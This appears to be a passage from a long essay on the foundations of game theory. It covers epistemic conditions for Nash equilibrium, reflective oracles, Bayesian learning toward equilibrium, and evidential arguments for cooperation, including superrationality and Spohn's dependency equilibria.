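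Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial and stresses that Aumann's claim depends on it. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* ends its discussion of such justifications "with dissatisfaction", partly because of doubts about common priors. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests that the assumption often works in practice because people have dealt with essentially the same reality for a long time and have learned a lot about it. Demski sees no good reason to make it for agents that choose their policies before learning anything, as updateless agents do. If he is right, the assumption is hardest to justify for some of the theories that the bound is meant to cover.

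Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, makes a different objection. Frahm argues that the model violates strategic independence, so a rational solution need not be a correlated equilibrium, and the concept is "an artifact rather than a natural consequence of Bayesian rationality". In the Chicken example, the players do need something beyond the payoff table, because they rely on private but related signals from some event. Two strangers without such signals cannot reach the outcome that pays 5 each.

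### What Nash equilibrium needs

Nash equilibrium requires stronger assumptions than correlated equilibrium does, and Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) examine how much stronger in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. They start with an almost trivial result. If every player is rational and knows their own payoffs and the others' choices, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players do not need to know that the others are rational, but knowing the others' choices is a strong requirement in a game where everyone moves at once.

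Their main results concern players who are uncertain about each other's choices. They interpret a mixed strategy for Column as a *conjecture*, a probability distribution that expresses what other players believe Column will do, rather than as Column choosing at random. If each of two players knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only *mutual knowledge*, which means that each player knows these facts but need not know that the other knows them.

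To prove this, suppose Row assigns positive probability to Column's action b. Row knows Column's payoffs, knows Column's conjecture about Row and knows that Column is rational, so b must be a best response to that conjecture. By the same argument, every action to which Column assigns positive probability is a best response to Row's conjecture. The two conjectures therefore form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

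In Chicken, the conditions exclude almost every conjecture. Suppose Row is 90% sure that Column will swerve, and Column knows this. Column can infer that Row will go straight, so Column's only best response is to swerve. But Row knows that Column will reason this way, so Row should be certain that Column will swerve, not just 90% sure. The only probabilities of Column swerving that Row can hold under the conditions are 0, 2/3 and 1, which correspond to the three Nash equilibria.

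With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need much stronger conditions, adding a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures to mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while a third player, Matt, bets on the result. Matt can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails with equal probability, independently of each other, so the gamble pays 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

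Aumann and Brandenburger then construct a situation in which Matt believes that the coins will match with probability 3/4, although he thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. The gamble is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The players share a prior, it is common knowledge that they are all rational, and each knows the others' conjectures. But these conjectures are not common knowledge, and the result is not a Nash equilibrium. Similar examples exist in which the players know that the others know the conjectures, and so on to any finite depth.

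These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach a Nash equilibrium by accident, without knowing anything, and a population of animals can evolve toward one. But none of the conditions can be dropped without putting something in its place, so rationality alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who claims that every reasoner ends up in one must explain how the players come to know each other's choices or conjectures.

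Aumann and Brandenburger admit that this is a strong assumption, but give a modest example in which a woman buying a car may know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and therefore what he expects of her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more general answer, that a player can work out the opponent's choice by imagining themselves in the opponent's position. Hans Jørgen Jacobsen made this precise in 1996. In his account, the player takes both positions in turn, behaves rationally in each and assumes that the opponent thinks the same way. The player's strategy and conjecture then form a Nash equilibrium.

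This answer should appeal to naturalists because it uses the players' similarity as a source of knowledge. However, a player who takes the opponent's position must then predict his or her own choice, and Isaac Levi objected in 1997 that nobody can predict their own choice while still deliberating about it. Even if Levi is wrong, two players may imagine different equilibria. In Chicken, each driver can settle on the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so both go straight.

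## The case that game theory should follow from decision theory

If two drivers crash because they settled on different equilibria, each has still played a best response to what they expected. Demski sees cases like this as a reason not to build game theory on Nash equilibrium. Its assumption that players somehow know which equilibrium they are in is hard to accept when a game has several. He thinks this casts doubt on the common knowledge that underlies the concept.

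Demski also finds it naive to assume that players simply respond as well as they can to one another. Suppose Row knows that Column will always choose the best response to Row's strategy. Row then does best to choose the strategy that will draw the most favorable response from Column. In Chicken, Row would commit to going straight whatever happens, Column would swerve, and Row would get 7. If both drivers reason like this, they crash. Demski concedes that reasoning at this higher level probably makes it harder to settle on an equilibrium. He uses the example only to argue that Nash equilibrium is a somewhat strange model and not the final answer.

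Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players have unlimited computation. For example, the game that pays out digits of the 200th busy beaver number has a Nash equilibrium that no player could feasibly work out.

Decision theory doesn't always give a unique answer either. Demski describes it as constraints on an agent's beliefs and choices that otherwise leave the agent free to believe what it likes. These constraints apply to one agent at a time. Nash equilibrium also requires the agent's strategy to fit what the other players actually do, and Demski sees no realistic account of how an agent would achieve this. A theory that met his demand would begin with an agent that maximises expected utility in some environment. It would then put several such agents into one environment, with no special rules about each other, and derive what they do.

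### Programs that predict one another

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) built a theory of this kind in *Reflective Oracles*, four years before Demski made these comments. They object that classical game theory needs an explicit list of players, when in the real world players are no more special than rocks or clouds. They therefore model both the players and their surroundings as computer programs.

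Matching Pennies shows that two ordinary programs cannot always predict each other and both respond optimally. Suppose Row and Column are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. If Row outputs heads, Column predicts this and outputs tails. But Row predicts that in turn and outputs tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out Row outputting tails.

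In practice, the programs would never finish, because Row's program would run Column's to see what it does, Column's would run Row's, and so on. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not help, because players that use it are no longer ordinary programs and it cannot predict them in general.

A *reflective oracle* is a different imaginary device, one that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. A query consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle O must satisfy two conditions:

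- If P(M returns 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M returns 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. This freedom is what prevents contradictions.

For example, let L be a program that queries the oracle on (L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. L is a version of the liar paradox. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, L returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must return 1 with certainty, which contradicts x < 1/2. If x is greater than 1/2, L returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must return 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, at which L also returns 1 half the time and the oracle may randomise.

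Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all queries at once. Any candidate oracle determines how programs that use it would behave, and that behaviour determines which answers would be correct. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one candidate gives answers that are correct for the behaviour it produces. Nash used the finite-dimensional version in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist, which helps explain the connection with game theory.

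### A causal agent that makes one query

The next step is to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. Its environment is a program W that contains the agent's program A. The agent has a model W(a) of what would happen if its output were replaced by the action a. If the agent is a robot, for example, W(a) could be a simulation of the world in which something overwrites the signal from the robot's decision-making component.

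Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that runs both versions of the world and returns 1 with probability

[u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1] / 2.

The average of this over all the randomness in the world exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle once, on (E, 1/2), and takes the action it returns. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle satisfies its two conditions on this query.

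In their example, a world pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75, E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs and keep the better one each time.

This agent avoids the trouble with the five- and ten-dollar bills because it neither conditions on an act it is certain not to take nor searches for proofs about itself. This works only because the modeller has supplied W(a). The construction puts the agent inside its world but assumes what would happen if the agent acted differently.

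### Nash equilibrium as a theorem

This design stays the same when the world contains several agents. Each agent i has a model Wᵢ(a), in which the world runs with agent i's output replaced by a and every other agent's program unchanged. Each agent forms its own program Eᵢ and makes the query (Eᵢ, 1/2).

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. The main theorem is that the strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its conditions on all the agents' queries. This is because the conditions hold for agent i's query exactly when agent i never takes an action with a lower expected payoff than the alternative, given how the other agents behave. So they hold for all the queries exactly when every agent plays a best response.

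In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose Row shows heads with probability r and Column with probability c. Row wins if the coins match, so heads is worth c to Row and tails is worth 1 − c. Row's program E therefore returns 1 with probability [c − (1 − c) + 1]/2 = c. Column wins if the coins differ, so Column's version of E returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

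If c were above 1/2, the oracle would make Row show heads every time. Then r would be 1 and Column's program would return 1 with probability 0, so the oracle would make Column show tails every time. But c would then be 0, a contradiction. If c were below 1/2, Row would always show tails and Column would always show heads, another contradiction. So c must be 1/2, and since c is neither 0 nor 1, r must be 1/2 as well. Both agents play the game's only Nash equilibrium, using randomness from the oracle rather than coin tosses in their own programs.

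Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Chicken, an oracle's answers can lead Row to go straight and Column to swerve, lead them to do the reverse, or lead each driver to swerve with probability two-thirds. All three sets of answers satisfy the conditions. Agents could know which equilibrium they are in because they consult an oracle whose answers already fit one. The oracle thus provides the knowledge of others' conjectures that Aumann and Brandenburger found Nash equilibrium to need. This does not explain why the oracle's answers fit that equilibrium and not another.

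The oracle may simply bring in equilibrium under another name. Fallenstein and colleagues lend this some support by proving a partial converse of their theorem. Given a finite set of programs that make a limited number of oracle calls and ask only about one another, one can construct a game in which each query is a player and any Nash equilibrium gives correct probabilities for the oracle's answers. Finding a reflective oracle for such a set is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. But the oracle is defined only in terms of programs and probabilities, without players or payoffs. The result does establish that classical game theory's special treatment of players is unnecessary, even if the oracle is as demanding an idealisation as equilibrium.

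### Where the equilibrium comes from

The agents play Nash equilibria partly because each model Wᵢ(a) replaces one agent's output and leaves the others unchanged. This is the usual notion of a unilateral deviation, written as a program. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, let action 1 be cooperation, with the payoffs divided by 3 to fit the scale. Cooperating yields 1/3 less than defecting whatever the twin does, so E returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle therefore returns 0 to each agent, and both defect.

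These agents defect even if their decision procedures are identical. Each is part of the environment and has no special rules for dealing with other agents, so they are naturalistic in both senses, but they reach the same conclusion as Savage's Row. Naturalism alone therefore does not make twins cooperate. To reach a different conclusion, the agents would need a different view of what else changes when their own output changes.

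The theorem also relies on Fallenstein and colleagues' stipulation that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they involve the same query. If the oracle could coordinate its answers to Row and Column in Matching Pennies, each answer could still be heads half the time, so both conditions would hold, but the coins could match in every round. Column would then lose every time, and its calculation would not reveal this, because it replaces Column's output and samples Row's separately. Independent calls make the agents' mixed strategies independent too, as Nash equilibrium requires, whereas correlated equilibrium allows the players' moves to depend on related signals.

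### Ratifiable choices

There was an earlier route from causal decision theory to Nash equilibrium. In 1983, Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best on the supposition that one has settled on it. He intended this as an amendment to his own evidential theory. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used the idea in a 1998 survey of causal decision theory to justify mixed Nash equilibria. As Fallenstein and colleagues describe their version, an agent first updates its beliefs on the evidence that it takes a certain action. The action is ratifiable if it then has the best expected causal consequences. In symbols, a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

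U(do(a) | I settle on a) ≥ U(do(b) | I settle on a),

where U is expected utility. The supposition after the bar is the same on both sides, so the agent's choice counts as evidence about the world, but its beliefs do not change again when it considers doing something else.

Suppose Column can predict Row's choice in Matching Pennies 90% of the time, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If Row settles on heads, Column will probably show tails. The expected payoff is then −0.8 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so heads is not ratifiable. Tails is not ratifiable for the same reason. But settling on a coin toss gives Row no clue about which side Column will show. If Row thinks both sides are equally likely, heads, tails and the coin toss all have an expected payoff of 0, so the coin toss is ratifiable.

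Ratifiability leads to equilibrium when each player can infer from settling on a strategy what the others have settled on. Suppose each player i who settles on sᵢ* expects the others to play s₋ᵢ*. Ratifiability then requires uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ*) for every alternative b, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium.

For twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, settling on cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate. But if the twin cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2, so cooperation is not ratifiable. Defection is ratifiable because it yields 1 against a twin who defects, while cooperating yields 0. A player can therefore treat the resemblance between twins as evidence and still defect, as long as the player holds the twin's move fixed in the final comparison. In Chicken, twins cannot ratify either swerving or going straight, but they can ratify swerving with probability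 2/3.

Fallenstein and colleagues regard their oracle conditions as similar to ratifiability, but applied to all players together. Ratifiability tests a choice against beliefs the agent already has. A reflective oracle must also supply accurate beliefs for every agent in the environment.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

The agents discussed so far know one another's programs. A more realistic agent would have to predict what others will do from their past actions. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game infinitely many times. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. A strategy here specifies what to do after every possible history of moves.

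Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, the players learn to predict how the game will continue. If they also maximise expected utility, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. It is enough for each player's prior to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the opponents' actual strategies.

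A very small prior probability is enough because a true hypothesis cannot keep predicting worse than others. If a player gives the truth a prior probability w, the player's beliefs assign any sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. Suppose w is one in a thousand, and each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Over the whole infinite game, the player's total score will be at most about ten bits worse than that of someone who knows the truth. A player who kept making substantially wrong predictions would fall further behind than that.

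This theorem fits Demski's demand well. The players do not assume that anyone is in equilibrium, and each treats the others' behaviour as one more thing to learn. But the theorem limits their payoffs less than one might expect, because repeated games often have many more equilibria than the game being repeated. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who value the future enough can cooperate forever in equilibrium if each will punish a defection by defecting from then on.

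### The search for a grain of truth

The difficulty is that players choose their strategies in response to their beliefs. A player may start with beliefs about a reasonable set of strategies, but the best response to those beliefs may lie outside the set. If the opponent reasons the same way, the player may have assigned the opponent's actual strategy a prior probability of zero.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The set also includes a strategy that never defects first. Against an opponent drawn from this set, the best plan is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That plan is also in the set,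 so two players who each expect such an opponent have a grain of truth. If the set also includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best plan is no longer always in the set. A player who may be facing a forgiving opponent can have reason to cooperate again after a defection, which none of the original strategies does.

John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 that this problem is typical. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2012, first appeared in 2001) explains his point with a version of Matching Pennies in which neither player knows the other's payoffs. Suppose each player thinks that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and that each cares only about the current round. In any round, each player's estimate will almost certainly make one side of the coin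 look slightly better, so the player will choose that side with certainty. Both players therefore expect a randomising opponent, but each actually uses a strategy that doesn't randomise and that the other's beliefs leave out.

Foster and Young go further and prove a result that doesn't depend on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. Before the game begins, a small random amount is added to every payoff, and each player sees only his or her own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever. In Foster and Young's example, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and no player knows how much the others like each one.

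If A confidently predicts that B will show tails, A will certainly choose the best response to tails. If B predicts well, B will foresee this and choose something else. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. Suppose it is B, who predicts from the history of play that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected utility at 0.127. Only finitely many predictions are possible at any point in the history, while B's utilities could have been any real numbers in a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Therefore, with probability one, some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not stay close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof also covers players who plan ahead.

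Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still see a pattern. Under a simple rule, *fictitious play*, each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. In games like Matching Pennies, the long-run frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium even though the players never adopt equilibrium strategies. Equilibrium can thus describe average behaviour without describing what any player believes or intends.

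### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem with reflective oracles. They used the class of all strategies that a probabilistic program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the entire class.

Some programs never finish and so assign no probability to some moves. The oracle distributes the missing probability among the moves. A program with the oracle can then combine the predictions of all the programs in the class into one Bayesian forecast, which itself belongs to a program in the class. An agent can find its best move under this forecast by querying the oracle about a program that compares the expected payoffs of the agent's options. The causal agent uses the same device, which keeps the best response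 in the class. AIXI gives no probability to environments that contain Bayesian agents as powerful as itself, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, concludes that an agent with the oracle has a grain of truth even in environments that contain its equals.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer probabilities, though we can never tell how close the current guess is. Reflective oracles are therefore less powerful than halting oracles, but no real computer could exactly run agents that depend on one.

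A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium when they do not know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents in repeated Matching Pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The agent that wants the coins to match repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always shows heads. They earn 2/3 and 1/3 a round, and either could earn 1 by exploiting the other. But each agent's prior makes it almost certain that any departure from this routine will lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so neither agent gathers the evidence that would correct this belief.

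To deal with this, Leike and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The extra randomness makes the agent explore. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response converges to 1, even in an unknown game. But the agents no longer always take the action with the highest expected utility given their beliefs. For unknown games, then, Leike and colleagues derive equilibrium from a rule that departs from the Bayesian decision theory they started with. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agents would behave after histories that never occur.

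### Known and unknown games

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, revisited both cases. The co-authors, who include Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a specific strategy that players can use to represent their uncertainty about an opponent, and it gives every strategy in the class at least some fixed fraction of its probability. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so Bayesian players in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Contrary to what Leike and colleagues had claimed, the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

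For unknown games, the paper proves that agents using Thompson sampling converge in any computable *extensive-form* game, in which players may make many moves and observe different things. The game does not have to repeat, and the agents may begin without knowing how many opponents they have, or even that they have any. This meets Demski's demand about as fully as possible, since an agent that doesn't know other players exist cannot apply special rules to them.

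The earlier impossibility results don't contradict these theorems, because the assumptions behind those results fail here. Nachbar's argument requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always picks moves to which the randomised strategy gives substantial probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it uses the oracle to determine what program number t would do, and does the opposite. So in the round matching its number, each deterministic program in the list makes a move to which this strategy gives no probability.

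The new theorems avoid Foster and Young's result partly because they allow only payoffs that a program can specify, while Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that could be any real number in some range. They also avoid it because the way the oracle fills the gaps left by programs that never finish can shift an agent's forecast enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Ties that have probability zero in Foster and Young's setting can then occur in every round. This way around the theorem is legitimate but odd, because it relies on the oracle adjusting the agents' beliefs about programs that never finish. It also doesn't work for players whose payoffs are arbitrary real numbers.

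Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player whose strategy is private to follow an equilibrium strategy from the start. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually played rock, the player might naturally choose paper. On their account, such players eventually reach equilibrium, but only if the grain-of-truth condition holds.

They also doubt the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle, which they call critical and find hard to justify. Suppose two drivers in Chicken consult different oracles, one on which Row goes straight and Column swerves, and another on which they do the reverse. If each driver uses the oracle that favours them, both go straight. Learning may not correct the mismatch, because a strategy that depends on one oracle may not be in the class that another oracle defines, so the players can lose their grain of truth. Wyeth and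 colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle may be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

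## The case that similar players can rationally leave Nash equilibrium

The agents in these theorems play Nash equilibria because each compares its acts while holding the others' behaviour fixed. Some philosophers, and more recently some computer scientists, think this is a mistake when the players are alike. If Row and Column think in the same way, Row's choice is evidence about Column's, and a rational Row should take that into account. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reasoning can lead both players to cooperate, although mutual cooperation is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium.

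### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a Newcomb problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. CDT agents take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change the contents and taking both gets them $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. EDT agents take only the opaque box, because those who do so almost always find the million.

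In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argues that the two prisoners each face Newcomb's problem. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1 million if the other declines the thousand. Neither prisoner can influence whether he gets the million himself. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction.

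Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the money depends on a process that could be used to predict the agent's choice. The best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in that predicament, such as the other prisoner. He may be a poor replica, but a poor one is enough to make evidential and causal reasoning disagree.

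Lewis thinks it rational to defect by taking the thousand "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because a prisoner who takes it has a thousand more than he would have had otherwise. But he argues that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem call for consistent answers. Anyone who would leave the thousand behind in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, while someone who would take both boxes should defect even against a twin.

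Leslie (1991) complains that Lewis does not accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which each person has a double who always acts as they do. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half only has to throw a stone at one in their own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as real causation for ensuring that things get done. Lewis could agree that the double will certainly throw a stone. He would deny that the double would have acted differently if the first person had not thrown one, and the two sides disagree about little else.

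### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. He called players *superrational* if they assume that a problem they all face in the same form has the same answer for each of them, and that they will all find it. A superrational player looks for the answer that is best if everybody gives it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so superrational players cooperate.

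The same reasoning applies to Chicken. If both drivers swerve with the same probability q, each expects 6q² + (2 + 7)q(1 − q) = 9q − 3q². This increases with q up to q = 1, so superrational drivers both swerve and get 6 each. The best symmetric arrangement that Aumann's players would obey gives each player 5.25.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty acquaintances, each of whom made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all nineteen others, and fourteen defected. Two superrational players do well together, but a player who assumes that every clever person is superrational will often be wrong.

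A related argument relies on the mirror principle, that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Wolfgang Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, accepts that cooperation can be rational but finds this argument too quick. Mutual defection also satisfies the principle, so a theory of rational choice must still explain why the players may choose between the two matching outcomes as if both were open to them. The principle's implications are also unclear when the players' situations differ, as they do in most games.

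### The evidential argument

An evidential decision theorist does not have to assume that both players will find the same answer. It is enough that Row's act makes a difference to how likely Row thinks it is that Column will cooperate. Suppose Row thinks that Column will make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has one of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better when

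2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4.

This is the same 75% match rate below which an FDT agent defects against an imperfect copy.

Lewis gives a general version of this threshold. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, declining the thousand has the higher conditional expected payoff when the reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2. In the payoff table used here, defecting always adds 1 and the other player's cooperation always adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. If the amounts are actually a thousand and a million, and value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, so a partner who is barely more informative than a coin toss would be similar enough.

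Lewis measures reliability as the average of two probabilities, that the players match if Row cooperates and that they match if Row defects. This average can be much lower than the share of games in which they match. Suppose Row and Column each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other. They match in 90.5% of games, well above 3/4. But Column is 95% likely to cooperate whatever Row does, so Lewis's average is only (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5, and Row expects 1.9 from cooperating and 2.9 from defecting. In general, if Column cooperates with probability α when Row cooperates and β when Row defects, Row expects 2α from cooperating and 1 + 2β from defecting, so cooperating is better only if α exceeds β by more than 1/2. Two people who each know the other is kind therefore have no evidential reason to cooperate unless their choices are also linked.

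The strongest argument for using such links comes from a game in which ignoring them looks foolish. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death goes wherever he has predicted the man will be. This is Matching Pennies against an opponent who can always predict the other player. *Functional Decision Theory* adds an offer. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 he can buy a coin whose fall even Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent turns the offer down. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he concludes that at least one of the cities already gives him a 50% chance or better. Yet he is certain that Death will find him if he doesn't use the coin. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, raised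 similar concerns about CDT in 2014.

A separate difficulty for EDT is that even twins who both follow it may defect if they have come to expect that of themselves. Suppose Row is almost certain that she will defect, and believes she would cooperate only if her hand slipped. A slip of her hand would be no evidence of what Column will do, so she doesn't treat her own cooperation as evidence of Column's, and she defects as she expected. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar example, in which an agent takes $1 instead of $100 because she believes she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck her brain.

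### Dependency equilibria

The evidential argument is about one player's choice. Making it part of game theory requires a condition that all the players' beliefs and choices satisfy together, and Spohn provides one. He first published it in 2003, but writes that he had thought of it 24 years before the 2007 paper and put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

Let p be a probability distribution over the pairs of acts that Row and Column may choose. Spohn interprets these probabilities as the players' beliefs, not as deliberate randomising. As a first approximation, p is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every act a that Row takes with positive probability and every alternative a′,

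Σ p(b | a)·u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′)·u(a′, b),

where both sums run over Column's acts b, and if the matching condition holds for Column. Each act that a player might take then has the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. The concept differs from Nash's and Aumann's only in the beliefs that Row uses for each act.

| Concept | Row's beliefs about b when playing a | Row's beliefs about b when considering a′ |
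|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | p(b) | p(b) |
| Correlated equilibrium | p(b \| a) | p(b \| a) |
| Dependency equilibrium | p(b \| a) | p(b \| a′) |

Spohn analyzes the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. One family of dependency equilibria contains an equilibrium for every number x between 0 and 1.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
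| **Row defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Row cooperates with probability x. Column cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Row cooperates and x/2 if Row defects. Row therefore expects 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x from cooperating and 1 + 2 × x/2 = 1 + x from defecting, so both acts are optimal. At x = 1/2, each player cooperates half the time and the players match with probability 3/4, the threshold at which an evidential player is indifferent.

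At the ends of this family, one act has probability 0 and the first approximation fails, since p(b | a′) has no value. Spohn's official definition avoids this by approaching p through distributions that leave nothing out. On this definition, p is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence p¹, p², p³, … that converges to p, in which each distribution gives every pair of acts a positive probability, and for which

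lim Σ pʳ(b | a)·u(a, b) ≥ lim Σ pʳ(b | a′)·u(a′, b)

for every act a that has positive probability under p and every alternative a′, with the same condition for Column. The limits are taken as r grows.

Mutual cooperation passes this test. Suppose mutual defection has a small positive probability ε, each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability ε², and mutual cooperation has the rest. As ε shrinks towards 0, the distribution converges to certain cooperation. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability ε²/(ε + ε²), which also goes to 0. So in the limit Row gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

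Mutual defection also passes. Suppose instead that each player cooperates with probability ε, independently of the other. Row's expected payoff is then 2ε from cooperating and 1 + 2ε from defecting. As ε approaches 0, these payoffs approach 0 and 1, so defecting is best.

The second construction works for any Nash equilibrium. When the players' acts are independent, p(b | a) and p(b | a′) both equal p(b), so Spohn's inequality becomes Nash's. Every Nash equilibrium is a limit of such independent distributions, and is therefore a dependency equilibrium. This result depends on how one treats acts of probability 0. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under a slightly stricter definition, also in use, some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria.

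The two sequences differ only in what they imply about acts that neither player takes. In the first, a player who defects can expect the other to defect too, while in the second, the other will defect if a player cooperates. The payoff table doesn't determine which sequence is right. Spohn's definition accepts any sequence, so cooperation counts as a rational possibility, but a player deciding whether to cooperate must still find out what an unexpected defection would be evidence of.

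### How much the concept allows

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, prove that if an outcome gives every player at least as much as a dependency equilibrium does, it is also a dependency equilibrium. On their understanding of rationality, players can therefore all be individually rational and still reach an outcome that cannot be improved for everyone at once. In Chicken, for instance, both drivers swerving is a dependency equilibrium.

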